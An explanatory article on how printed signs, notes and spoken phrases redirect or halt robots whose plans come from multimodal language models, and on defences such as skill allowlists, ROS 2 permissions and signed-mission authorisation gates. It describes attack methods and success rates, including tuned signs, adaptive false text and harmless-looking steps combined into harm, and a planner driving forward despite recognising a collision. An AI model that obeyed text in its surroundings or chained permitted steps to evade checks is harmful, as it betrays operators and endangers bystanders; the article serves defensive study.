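# Action-level guardrails and cross-checks for robots planned by multimodal language models

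## How a language-model robot acts, and how text in the scene can redirect it

A multimodal language model is a neural network that takes text and images as input and produces text. Since the early 2020s, roboticists have used such models as planners. An operator gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the model combines it with images from the robot's cameras to produce a sequence of actions for the robot to carry out. This spares engineers from programming every task by hand and helps the robot cope with rooms and objects that nobody described to it in advance. However, any text in the cameras' view enters the same model as the operator's instruction, so a person can change what the robot does by putting a sign on a wall, without access to the robot, its software or its network.

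Some defences train or instruct the model to ignore such text. A guardrail, by contrast, is a component outside the planner that can block, change or delay a proposed plan or action, whatever led the planner to propose it.

### From the instruction to the motors

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for checking robot actions against an authorised task, describes a hospital delivery robot. An operator asks it to carry a package of medicine from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The task allows the robot to use the public corridor, carry that package and run its obstacle sensors, but not to enter private offices, record video, carry a different package or deliver to another station. On the way, the camera picks up a printed notice that redirects deliveries to Station 103. The notice may be malicious, out of date or true. The planner treats it as a change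 of task and plans a route to Station 103 that involves no collision or excessive speed.

Before the notice appears, the command passes through several layers of software. Perception software works out where the robot is, recognises objects and text in the camera images, and updates the semantic map, which is the robot's record of places and objects with their labels and connections. Papers often call this map a world model. In the hospital it would hold the pharmacy desk, the corridor and both stations. The planner then receives the instruction, the images or a description of the map, and a list of skills. A skill is a named operation, such as goto or grab, that conventional robot software carries out. Here the planner might output three skill calls: grab the package, go to Station 101, release the package. For the second call, navigation software looks up the station's position and computes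 a path, a motion controller turns the path into wheel speeds, and the motor drives turn the speeds into current. New images arrive while the robot moves and the loop runs again, so a notice halfway down the corridor can lead the planner to change a plan that was correct at the pharmacy desk.

A survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, treats this loop as a chain that starts with the operator's task, the stored context (history, memory, retrieved documents) and the raw sensor observation. The robot turns these into a structured state, which corresponds to the semantic map. The model reasons about that state and produces a plan, which becomes executable actions. Each action changes the robot and then the world around it, and the sensors observe the result. The notice enters the chain with the observation, while the operator's task stays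 unchanged. The camera and text recognition work correctly, but the planner treats text that is only part of the scene as an instruction. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from attacks that corrupt the image itself. The distinction matters in practice because a sharper camera would not prevent this failure and would make the notice easier to read.

An enforcement point is a place in the software or hardware that every action must pass through before it reaches the motors. The chain has several. A check between the planner and the first skill can examine the whole plan and compare its destination with the one the operator named. It is an enforcement point only if every revised plan also passes through it. A check that ran only once, at the pharmacy desk, would have approved the trip to Station 101 and missed the later change. A check at the skill call can examine one concrete action, with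 its arguments and the robot's current state. Liu and colleagues describe this interface as the privilege boundary because it is where a model's output gains the power to move things.

Further down, a filter between the motion controller and the motors works only with positions and speeds. It can keep the robot from running into a nurse, but it does not distinguish one station from another. Safety-rated functions, such as a monitored stop, come last. Engineers build them and certify them to a stated reliability, separately from the ordinary control software.

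*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser division into perception, planning and control. Guardrails at the perception stage inspect the instruction and the camera view before planning starts. They can reject a request early and with little computation, but no action passes through them, so they are not enforcement points in the sense used here. Later checks react more slowly but have more information.

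Some robots have fewer of these places. Vision-language-action models produce motor commands directly from images and words, and they may expose no separate map, reasoning or plan to check. In that case, the component closest to the motors has to do the checking.

### Dangerous actions, off-task actions and robots that stop

The diverted delivery is an off-task action, meaning an action outside what the operator asked for, whether or not it is physically dangerous. A plan that follows an attacker's text instead of the operator's task is a hijacked plan, and it can be physically safe. Chepuri and Srivastava describe other cases, in which a robot arm safely moves the wrong container or a service robot switches on a camera when the task needs only navigation. A safety check that covers only collisions, force and speed will approve all of these actions because they meet its criteria. Catching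 them requires a record of what the operator authorised, stored where text in the scene cannot alter it.

Detecting dangerous actions requires knowledge of the physical world and what causes harm in it. Comparing the plan with the operator's request isn't enough, because the request itself might have the robot block a fire exit.

Attacks can also stop a robot from working. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) placed text in simulated scenes both to cause harmful behaviour and to make robots fail at legitimate tasks. With Qwen3-VL as the planner, the harmful attacks succeeded 75% of the time, and the attacks on availability lowered the planning success rate by 76.67%. For GPT-4o the figures were 59% and 56.60%. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes halting robots with short spoken phrases that pass for ordinary safety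 alerts. Several defences in that work only replaced outright stops with other disruptions, in which the robot waited or kept acknowledging the alert. Deleting safety words from the audio would end the attack, but it would also prevent the robot from hearing a real warning.

Blocking actions cannot fix a stall and can easily cause one. If a guardrail refuses a trip to the wrong station, Station 103, and the robot then stands in the corridor, the right station still has not received the medicine. Stalls call for a progress check that tests whether the task has advanced in the time allowed and, if it has not, whether anyone has told the operator.

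A robot can meet an attacker's goal and still finish its operator's task in the same run. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) score each run on whether the attacker's goal was met and whether the operator's task was finished, which gives four possible outcomes. For example, a hospital robot could film a private office and then deliver to Station 101 on time, and a test that measured only deliveries would give that run a perfect score. Their experiments ran in a household simulator and represented a printed notice by adding its text to the planner's list of observations.

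### Two studies with signs

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs against four systems. In the first, a drone must make an emergency landing on either an empty rooftop or a crowded one. In the second, the DriveLM driving system waits at a crossing while people walk in front of it. In the third, a drone running the CloudTrack tracking system searches for a particular police car, and the sign is on a decoy. In the fourth, another vehicle blocks the path of a small real vehicle, and the correct command is to stop. The attacker could not touch the robots or see inside the model, but knew the task and the model's standing instructions and could query the model beforehand. An automated search chose each sign's text and colours using one set of images, and the team then tested the signs on other images.

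The table gives the share of cases in which the model produced the attacker's chosen output. The first three rows come from those unused images and the last two from the real vehicle.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
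| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign show that InternVL, an open-weights model, gave the attacker's preferred driving command a third of the time with no attack, so the sign accounts for only about 18 of its 51 percentage points. On the images used in the search, GPT-4o's rates were close to those in the table: 72.8% for landing, 81.8% for driving and 92.0% for tracking. The introduction to *CHAI* gives 95.5% for tracking, but its results table does not support that figure. The figures for the real vehicle appear to come from scoring photographs taken by its camera, not from counting collisions.

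The landing task also ran in a closed loop, with a simulated drone flying the whole manoeuvre. The drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but went to the hazardous one in 92% of runs when the sign was present.

One of the GPT-4o explanations in Burbano and colleagues' paper is more worrying than the averages. The model identified the vehicle ahead and recognized that moving forward could cause a collision, but still output a command for the vehicle it was controlling to go forward because of the sign.

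Plain printed notes can also redirect a robot's plan, though less often than the signs *CHAI* tuned through a search. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a real table where a robot arm was to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets, with a printed note below the baskets. They tested 20 attack notes and one harmless note with three table arrangements, three versions of the operator's command and three models, repeating each combination ten times for a total of 5,670 trials. An attack succeeded when the item and basket in the model's plan matched what the note demanded. In the 1,800 attack trials for each model, the success rate was 27.0% for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never diverted a plan. No arm carried out the plans, so the study doesn't show how many of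 the diversions would have survived execution.

Success rates varied widely between families of notes. One family of five notes never worked on any model, while another worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. The attack success rate was higher when the operator spelled out the full sorting rule than with the least detailed command. It rose from 19.2% to 31.8% on GPT-4o and from 21.3% to 41.2% on Gemini. In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note.

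All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well resist signs better, but the available evidence on newer models doesn't test this. *SayDo* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on hazardous robot tasks without sign attacks. In closed-loop control, the rate of unsafe actions was 40%, or 25% when the scene offered a safe way to finish the task. These rates are a reason not to let the planner be the last check on its own actions.

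### What an action-level defence assumes

Samarakoon and colleagues also tried three remedies that apply before the robot acts. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut GPT-4o's rate from 27.0% to 6.7%, and Gemini's to 0.3%. Asking the same model, in a separate call, whether the plan matched the command left GPT-4o's rate at 4.1% and Gemini's at 2.9%. Either remedy brought Qwen's rate to zero. Masking all text in the image reduced every model's rate to zero without hurting performance on this task, but it would not work for a hospital robot that has to read station numbers and medicine labels.

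Action-level defences assume that the planner may be fully compromised. In Chepuri and Srivastava's threat model, the adversary controls every unauthenticated input and can choose the planner's output directly. It knows the rules of the action check and adapts after each acceptance or refusal. It cannot forge the operator's approval, alter the check or its clock, tamper with the software that estimates the robot's state, or send motor commands that bypass the enforcement point.

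This pessimistic assumption is useful because the protection no longer depends on which model does the planning or how it was trained. However, the protection then depends entirely on the trusted part. If the map used by the check has the labels of Stations 101 and 103 swapped, the medicine goes to the wrong place even when the rule is enforced perfectly. This kind of check also can't make a compromised planner useful, because it can refuse a bad action but can't supply a good one.

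### How tests score a guardrail

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful or unauthorised result, as each study defines it. Both sign studies mostly scored what the model wrote, whereas Nagaraja and colleagues counted the adversarial steps that the simulator confirmed, so the rates from these studies should not be ranked together.

Wang and colleagues use four further measures to evaluate guardrails, though their attacks altered the operator's instruction and involved no signs. Bypass rate is the share of attacks in which the guardrail never intervenes, and hazard success rate is the share in which the simulator reaches the harmful end state. False positive rate is the share of safe instructions that the guardrail blocks, and task completion rate is the share of safe tasks that the guarded robot finishes.

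In an invented example, a robot makes 100 simulated trips past the notice, and the harmful outcome is medicine left at Station 103. The planner adopts the diversion in 90 trips and ignores it in 10. The guardrail intervenes in 60 of the 90, but in 5 of those the planner tries again and the package still reaches Station 103. Of the 30 diverted trips the guardrail misses, 25 reach the station and 5 end at a locked door. The attack success rate, measured on the planner's output, is 90%. The bypass rate is 40%, because it counts the 30 missed diversions and the 10 trips where there was nothing to stop. The hazard success rate is 30%, because 25 missed trips and 5 retries leave medicine at Station 103.

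Suppose the robot then makes 100 ordinary deliveries with no notice in the scene. The guardrail wrongly blocks 8, a false positive rate of 8%, and the robot completes 70, a task completion rate of 70%. Whether that is a good result depends on how many deliveries the same robot completes without the guardrail. If it completes 75, the guardrail has reduced completed deliveries by five, and three of the eight it blocked would have failed anyway. This baseline varies a good deal between planners. In *SayDo*, GPT-6 Astra left 28% of the harmless closed-loop tasks unfinished, compared with 9% to 12% for four of the other models.

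Which end states the test counts as harmful can matter more than any of this arithmetic. If the test had counted only collisions, fires and injuries, the hazard success rate for the same 100 trips past the notice would have been zero, even though 30 packages of medicine ended up at the wrong station.

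## Restricting the skills and arguments a planner can use

The simplest guardrail limits what the planner can make the robot do. Engineers write a fixed list of skills, the arguments each skill takes, and the values each argument may have. A small program, the validator, checks every call from the planner against this list and blocks any call the list doesn't allow. A sign can still change the planner's output, but the robot will carry out only calls that the engineers allowed.

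### Closed lists and free code

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early and strict version of this restriction for a kitchen robot. The researchers drew up 551 skills, such as picking up a particular object, and used the more reliable ones in their experiments. The language model gave each skill on the list a probability of being the right next step and never wrote commands itself. A second model estimated the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, ran the skill with the highest product and repeated the process until the top choice was "done". For example, if no sponge is in view, "pick up the sponge" might get 0.6 from the language model but only a 0.1 chance of success, for a product of 0.06. The robot would instead run "find a sponge" if its scores were 0.3 and 0.9, for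 a product of 0.27.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan planned correctly 84% of the time and completed 74% of the tasks. Ahn and colleagues also tested a version that let the model write its steps freely and then replaced each step with the most similar skill on the list. This version planned correctly 74% of the time, but it also lacked SayCan's estimates of whether each skill would succeed. A version that chose from the list without those estimates planned correctly 67% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that a closed list makes plans more accurate.

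*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) let the planner write Python programs. A program can contain loops and arithmetic, so the robot can move right until it sees an apple even if nobody has built a skill for that. Before running a program, the system checked that it had no import statements, no names beginning with two underscores and no calls to exec or eval, two functions that run text as code. The program could then call only the perception and movement functions that the researchers supplied. This check protects the computer more than the robot's surroundings, because it doesn't limit the speed that a program passes to a movement function or establish that a loop will ever stop.

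In a simulated tabletop test, the code-writing planner succeeded in 62% to 89% of trials on spatial tasks, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, depending on how unfamiliar the task was. The comparison planner, which wrote its steps in ordinary language, could not attempt these tasks. On the multi-step tasks that both could attempt, the success rates were 80% to 98% with code and 64% to 88% without it.

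Many robots run on Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a set of software tools and libraries that a robot's programs use to exchange messages. *Structured Authority Injection* (2026) describes wrappers that present ROS functions to a language model as structured tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and outside software. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give the model eight such tools and place a validator between the model and the tools.

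*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) instead gave a coding agent terminal access to ROS 2, with documentation and a few example programs but no fixed list of skills. Running on Claude Opus 5, the agent succeeded in 99.0% of trials on CaP-Bench, a set of seven simulated manipulation tasks. Three earlier agents that used predefined functions scored between 68.3% and 81.0%, but they ran on older models. Most of the gap also comes from a single task, nut assembly, on which the best of the three succeeded in 9% of trials and OpenRUA in 100%. Still, the highest score came from a design with no skill list to enforce, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to restrict skills. In about half of its episodes, the agent wrote its own control programs that used sensor feedback to adjust the motion. A guardrail for such a robot has to work at the ROS 2 interface or closer to the motors.

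The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) also describes a compromise called Code-BT. It compiles the model's program into a behaviour tree, a structured controller that supports constrained execution.

### How a validator handles a call

Suppose the hospital robot's planner outputs a call to goto with two arguments, Station 101 and a speed of 0.8 metres per second. The validator works through it in order:

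1. It parses the output into one skill name and a set of named arguments. If the text doesn't fit the agreed format, the call fails here.
2. It looks up the skill name. A call to an unknown skill fails, however reasonable the planner's explanation for it.
3. It checks each argument's type and value. The place must be on the list of places, and the speed must be a number within the permitted range.
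4. It confirms that no required argument is missing or ambiguous. If one is, it rejects the call or asks the operator.
5. It passes the call to the skill, or returns a reason for the refusal, and writes the decision to a log.

The fourth step matters because software often fills gaps by guessing. If the planner names a station that doesn't exist, a program could pick the closest match and carry on, as Ahn and colleagues did with skills in their free-text experiment. Chepuri and Srivastava's design forbids the software from replacing an unknown object with the nearest one or inferring a destination from untrusted text. A guess would let whoever wrote the sign influence an argument that the planner never properly specified. The design does allow a language model to convert free-form output into the agreed format, provided that a deterministic program then checks the result.

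In Cardenas and colleagues' system, the validator limits a small wheeled robot to a speed of 1.0 metre per second and a turning rate of 1.5 radians per second. It rejects any faster command and sends back the reason so that the model can plan again. These limits apply only to direct velocity commands. When the model sends a destination to the navigation software, the validator checks that the robot may use that interface and leaves the speed to lower-level software.

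With only a speed limit, the model could still move the robot in other ways, such as through a second command channel or by changing the robot's settings. Cardenas and colleagues therefore allow the model to use only the velocity channel, the navigation interface and read-only sensors, and disable service calls and changes to settings. The model receives a description of everything the robot's software can do, but this description does not give it permission to use any of those functions.

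They tested four models with commands that invited them to break the limits, for example by going as fast as possible. The models proposed forbidden actions at rates that differed by a factor of up to 4.8, but the validator enforced the same limits on all four.

A compromised planner can use the reason for a rejection to work out which argument to change on its next attempt. With a fixed list, however, retrying can at most lead it to a call that the engineers already allow.

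### Loading only the skills a task needs

A robot's full list of skills has to cover every job it might do, so most of the list is irrelevant to the current job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that AI agents typically have access to all their tools, even when the current task doesn't require them. Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, gives a program only the access it needs for its function. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies this rule to the current task, so that permissions change as the task evolves and any wider access requires explicit authorisation. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and argues for granting risky tools only when the task needs them and someone has authorised them.

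In the following invented example, a hospital robot has to deliver a package. It knows 40 places, 25 objects and 15 doors, has three speed settings, and can record videos of three lengths. The delivery needs goto, pick and place, but not recording or opening doors. The last column also limits the arguments to the pharmacy desk, Station 101 and the one package.

| Skill and arguments | Full list | Three skills loaded | Arguments limited too |
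|---|---|---|---|
| goto (place, speed) | 120 | 120 | 6 |
| pick (object) | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| place (object, place) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| record video (place, length) | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| open door (door) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total possible calls | 1,280 | 1,145 | 9 |

Removing two skills eliminates only 135 of the 1,280 calls, about 11%, but it also prevents any sign from making the planner start a recording. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of protection. Removing the skills doesn't turn off the camera, which the robot needs to navigate, or control what happens to images the planner already receives. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats data as a separate level of least privilege, at which the system limits how much a tool returns to the model and removes sensitive parts.

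Loading only three skills still allows the diverted delivery, because going to Station 103 is one of the 1,145 remaining calls. Limiting the arguments prevents it, but the validator then needs a trustworthy statement of the task, such as a mission signed by the operator. The planner must not choose the limits itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may request broader permissions than the operator intended, so the system should set the permissions from the operator's request before text in the corridor can affect them.

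*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) goes further and recommends giving the program that executes a plan only the tools it needs for the current step. The delivery robot would have only `pick` at the pharmacy desk, `goto` in the corridor and `place` at the station, so it could not put the medicine down halfway. If the corridor were blocked, the robot might need new permission before it could do anything else useful.

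There is little evidence on how much per-task limits protect robots. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites AgenTRIM, which filters tools at each step, but AgenTRIM was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark for software agents. The paper also notes that the field has no agreed criteria for judging such limits, and recommends measuring wrongly denied actions, the burden on users and delay, as well as the attacks prevented.

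### Permissions in ROS 2

A validator can't protect the robot if the planner's software can bypass it and send messages straight to the motors. ROS 2 has an optional security layer, SROS 2, that can prevent this. It encrypts messages, gives each program a certificate that proves its identity, and controls which channels each program may use. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid robot security, SROS 2 can reject unauthorised programs that try to publish on a robot's control channels. Engineers can use it to let the planner's program send messages only to the validator, and to reserve the velocity channel for the validator and the navigation software.

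The developer still has to write the rules, though *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a tool that generates them by inspecting the programs running on the robot and the channels they use. This saves work, but the generated rules may permit more than they should. For example, if the video recorder is running during the inspection, the rules will allow it. For robots operated over the internet, *ROS2 Connect* (2026) applies a similar restriction at the network link, where its server forwards data only for channels listed in advance.

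These permissions apply to programs and channels, so they don't show whether a particular command makes sense. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) notes that a compromised language model can issue well-formed commands without setting off any alarm at this level. A command to go to Station 103, for example, comes from the right program, on the right channel, in the right format. The layer doesn't check whether sensor data is true either. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) notes that its guarantees begin once a message enters the protected system, so they don't cover whether the message matches the robot's physical state. This part of the robot has also received little research. Liu and colleagues, who collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to August 2026, list middleware and networking among the areas that researchers have comparatively neglected.

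### Permitted steps can add up to harm

Even the nine calls in the last column of the table allow about 3.5 billion different ten-step plans, compared with roughly 10³¹ for the full list. Many of these plans are impossible because a skill's preconditions fail, for instance when the robot tries to put down a package it isn't holding. Others are possible but wrong, such as delivering the medicine to Station 101, picking it up again and taking it back to the pharmacy desk. A validator that examines one call at a time will approve this whole plan because each call is on the list, including the one that sends the robot to the pharmacy desk, which it needs for returning packages that nobody accepts.

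Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, measured how far an attacker can exploit this gap by combining steps that look harmless individually but cause harm together. The attacker gave the robot commands directly rather than through signs. In a household simulator, more than 80% of the attempts got past a safety prompt on each of eight models, and 60% to 75% of those then produced the intended harm. On a real robot arm, 18 of 20 attempts passed and the arm carried out 12 of them, even though its built-in limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles were on throughout.

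The researchers used safe stand-ins for people and dangerous substances, and they told the planner where the objects were. An arm that had to find the objects itself might have failed more often. The result is still strong evidence against relying on a skill list alone, because the attack required neither a forbidden skill nor excessive speed.

They also tried a formal checker that compared the planner's output with predefined safety rules. With GPT-4o as the planner, it reduced the share of attempts that got through from 93.2% to 76.5%. Two defences borrowed from chatbots left the rate at 86.1% and 88.7%. For these three defences, the study doesn't report the share of attempts that went on to cause harm. The formal checker blocked the most attempts, but it came from another field, and rules written for a particular robot and building might catch more.

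### Lost tasks and upkeep

A planner restricted to a closed list of skills can't complete a task that requires a skill outside the list. Ahn and colleagues named the range and capabilities of the skills as SayCan's main bottleneck. To add drawers, they had to give the new skills descriptions, estimates of success and an example for the model. SayCan then planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only 33% of them, because the arm often failed at the movements.

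Per-task limits have a different drawback because they block skills the robot already has. If the usual corridor is closed and the only other route goes through a door, the delivery robot in the example can't take it because its task doesn't allow it to open doors. It will stall in the corridor unless it can report the problem and request the door-opening skill. The number of deliveries lost this way depends on how often conditions change, so a hospital would have to measure it with its own tasks.

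Someone also has to maintain the list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the work between developers, who tie permissions to tasks and decide which actions are always out of scope, and deployers, who adapt the limits to the site and decide when an action needs new approval. In a hospital, the robot's manufacturer would define goto and its speed range, while staff would add a station when it opens and remove it when it closes. Copying place names automatically from the semantic map would be less work, but a false sign seen by the cameras could then add a destination that the list is supposed to exclude.

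## Checking each action against the task the operator authorised

Limiting a skill's arguments keeps the medicine away from Station 103 only if something outside the planner records that it should go to Station 101. An ordinary safety check doesn't have this record, and it approves the trip because the trip isn't dangerous. Stopping the diversion requires another check that compares each action with the task the operator authorised.

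Chepuri and Srivastava define safety and authorisation separately. An action is safe if it satisfies the safety rules in the robot's current state, and authorised if the operator's task permits it in that state and at that time. They call a plan "safety-compliant mission hijacking" if the robot can carry it out, every action in it is safe, and at least one action is unauthorised.

Many other guardrails have the same gap. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes defences for language-model planners, most of which block malicious instructions or enforce safety constraints on plans. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which looks for hazards in the operator's command and uses fixed rules to authorise it, reject it or ask for more information. In the hospital example, SafeGate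 would examine the command to deliver to Station 101 before the robot saw the notice. It also checks the plan during execution, but against conditions derived from the hazards it found, and a trip to another nurse station might not violate any of them.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, apply "unauthorised" more broadly than to a single task. They use it for actions outside a deployment policy, meaning the standing rules for a robot in a particular environment. Their system intercepted 96.2% of such actions in simulation. However, a standing policy for this hospital would have to allow trips to both stations, because the robot makes legitimate deliveries to each.

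### From a request to a signed mission

AuthGuard-R first turns the operator's request into a structured record called a mission. The mission names the robot and lists the actions, objects and regions it may use. It also includes an expiry time, conditions on the robot's state, and numerical limits such as a top speed. A language model may suggest these entries. A deterministic program then checks the format, and the operator reads and confirms the record. If the request is ambiguous, the software must ask the operator to clarify it. For example, a request to bring "the package" to "the office" can't become a mission until the operator has specified which package and which office. Similarly, a request to inspect a room leaves open whether the robot may record there.

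The software then writes the mission as a record in a fixed format and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the record changes. The operator digitally signs the hash with a private key, and the gate can use the matching public key to verify that this operator approved exactly this record. The original sentence stays on file to help people understand the mission, but the gate doesn't use it.

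Each mission also contains a one-time number. Without it, an attacker could reuse a signed mission that the robot had completed but that had not yet expired, such as an earlier delivery to Station 103. The gate keeps a register of completed, revoked and expired missions and refuses to run them. This works only if nobody can restore the register to an earlier copy, for instance after a crash. The signature also covers the robot's identity, so permission for a small delivery robot doesn't carry over to an industrial arm that uses the same action names.

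### How the gate decides

Planners express actions in different forms, such as tool calls, Python code or free text, so AuthGuard-R converts each proposed action into a standard record of its type, object, starting point, destination, numerical values and tool. It also labels where each value came from: the operator, a supervisor, a trusted sensor, the camera, audio, a retrieved document, memory or the model. The label determines which fields the value may change, so text from the camera can describe the corridor but can't set a new destination. The label doesn't indicate whether the value is true.

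The gate verifies the signature, the expiry time, the register entry and the robot's identity. It then tests whether the action belongs to the mission:

Auth(M, a, s, t) = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₘ

Here M is the signed mission, a is the proposed action, s is the robot's state and t is the time. Each C is a single yes-or-no check, and the symbol ∧ means "and", so one failed check is enough to refuse the action. An independent safety gate examines the same action, and the controller runs it only if both gates accept:

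Execute(s, a, t) = Auth(M, a, s, t) ∧ Safe(s, a)

The table applies these checks to the diverted delivery. The mission follows Chepuri and Srivastava's hospital example, but the robot number, speeds and current time are invented.

| Field | Signed mission | Proposed action | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Robot 7 | Robot 7 | Pass |
| Action | goto, pick or place | goto | Pass |
| Object | The medicine package | The medicine package | Pass |
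| Route | Public corridor | Public corridor | Pass |
| Destination | Station 101 | Station 103 | Fail |
| Speed | Up to 1.0 metre per second | 0.8 metres per second | Pass |
| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:10 | Pass |
| Recording | Not permitted | None | Pass |
| Source of the destination | Operator or supervisor | Camera | Fail |

The safety gate would allow this action, but the authorisation gate blocks it. The destination check would fail even if the planner's output listed Station 103 as the operator's choice, because the station isn't in the mission.

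The source labels matter more when a mission leaves a choice open. Suppose the operator signs a mission that allows delivery to either Station 101 or Station 102. A false sign could determine which station gets the medicine, and the destination check would pass either way. To prevent this, the software would have to trace the planner's choice back to the sign, which is difficult because a language model processes all its input together. In Chepuri and Srivastava's experiments, the test software assigned the labels. A robot in a real corridor would need another reliable way to assign them.

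Permissions can also change as the task proceeds. Once the robot has put the medicine down at Station 101, the mission's rules can change so that the robot may no longer pick it up. This would stop the plan in which the robot delivers the medicine and then takes it back to the pharmacy desk. A fixed list of permitted skills would allow each step of that plan individually.

When the gate blocks an action, it logs the reason, and the robot can stop or ask the operator for a decision. If the gate fails, the robot must not run the planner's output directly. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or calling for help.

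Checking only whether the robot had finished its task would miss the runs in which it also met the attacker's goal. In the household simulations by Nagaraja and colleagues, this happened in 10 of 80 single-robot runs and in 13 of 30 runs with teams of two or three robots. A mission to put food in the fridge doesn't include breaking a mug, so a check on each action would have refused that step and let the rest of the work continue. Every robot in a team also needs its own check. When the false text appeared only in the first robot's observations, the second robot still acted on it in all five runs, because one call to the model planned for both.

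### The tests of AuthGuard-R

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested the authorisation gate on actions they had written themselves. Eleven were off-task but physically acceptable, and seven were legitimate. The safety gate alone let all eleven off-task actions through, which was certain in advance because the researchers had chosen actions that met its rules. Adding the authorisation gate blocked all eleven and still let all seven legitimate actions through. The study's breakdown by type of attack covers only ten of the eleven.

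Seven legitimate actions are too few to show that the gate rarely blocks ordinary work. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of all legitimate actions would still accept all seven in a random sample about 13% of the time.

The researchers then gave tasks to two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, and added false text to their observations, presented as, for example, text read by a camera or a speech transcript. Half the trials used fixed templates for this text, and in the other half a second model rewrote it after seeing the planner's previous answer.

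| Planner | False text | Trials | Off-task actions proposed | Rejected by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed templates | 60 | 11 (18.3%) | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 60 | 12 (20.0%) | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed templates | 60 | 50 (83.3%) | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 60 | 36 (60.0%) | 36 |
| Total | | 240 | 109 (45.4%) | 109 |

The planners differed greatly in how often they followed the false text, but no off-task action got past the gate, as intended. Both models are weak by late-2026 standards, but a stronger planner would mainly change how many off-task actions reach the gate.

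The 109 rejections are weaker evidence than 109 independent tests would be, because the gate makes the same fixed comparison every time. Ten trials in which the planner chooses the wrong object mostly test one comparison ten times. Only the handwritten actions tested whether the gate would reject the use of a tool or sensor outside the mission, because the planner never attempted this in the 40 live trials where false text was meant to make it do so.

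All 240 live trials were attacks, run on written records of actions without a simulator or a physical robot. The study therefore can't show how many deliveries a guarded robot would complete. It also gives formulas for the delay but no measurements. Chepuri and Srivastava describe their results as preliminary and leave tests with a full simulator and ROS 2 to future work.

### Missions that are wrong, broad or out of date

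Chepuri and Srivastava also prove that an attacker can get an unauthorised action past the gate only by forging a signature or finding two missions with the same hash, both of which are practically impossible with modern cryptography. But they assume that the gate compares actions with the mission correctly, that the standard record describes what the robot will physically do, and that the robot's estimate of its own position is right. The proof therefore doesn't cover most of the places where an ordinary software bug could let an off-task action through. For example, if the conversion software turned two different tool calls into the same record, the gate could approve the wrong one without any forgery.

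The proof also covers only what the mission contains, which may differ from what the operator meant. If the operator confirms Station 103 by mistake, the gate will enforce the mistake. A milder version occurred in the experiments, when one mission allowed the robot to return to its base but left out the intended condition that its battery had to be low. The gate accepted a return that the researchers had meant to forbid, then refused it when they added the condition and replayed the action. The table of results doesn't count this case as a failure of the gate, which is a fair measure of the gate but not of the system as a whole. A hospital would have to write correct missions every day, for many tasks, without researchers looking for missing conditions.

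An accurate mission can still protect very little if it is too broad. If it allows delivery to any nurse station, for example, the diverted trip passes every check on its destination. Operators will be tempted to write broad missions because narrow ones cause more refusals and more requests for new signatures. A hospital that widens its missions after each complaint could end up with a gate that enforces them strictly but refuses almost nothing. The tests don't address this pressure because the researchers wrote the missions and no hospital staff had to work with them.

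The notice in the corridor may also be true. Even if Station 101 really has closed, the gate blocks the new destination, because it checks only who authorised a change and not whether the change is sensible. The medicine stays on the robot until the operator signs a new version of the mission for Station 103. Chepuri and Srivastava propose testing pairs of identical changes, one with a new signature and one without, to find out whether a defence blocks the attack and still permits the real update. They don't yet report results for such pairs.

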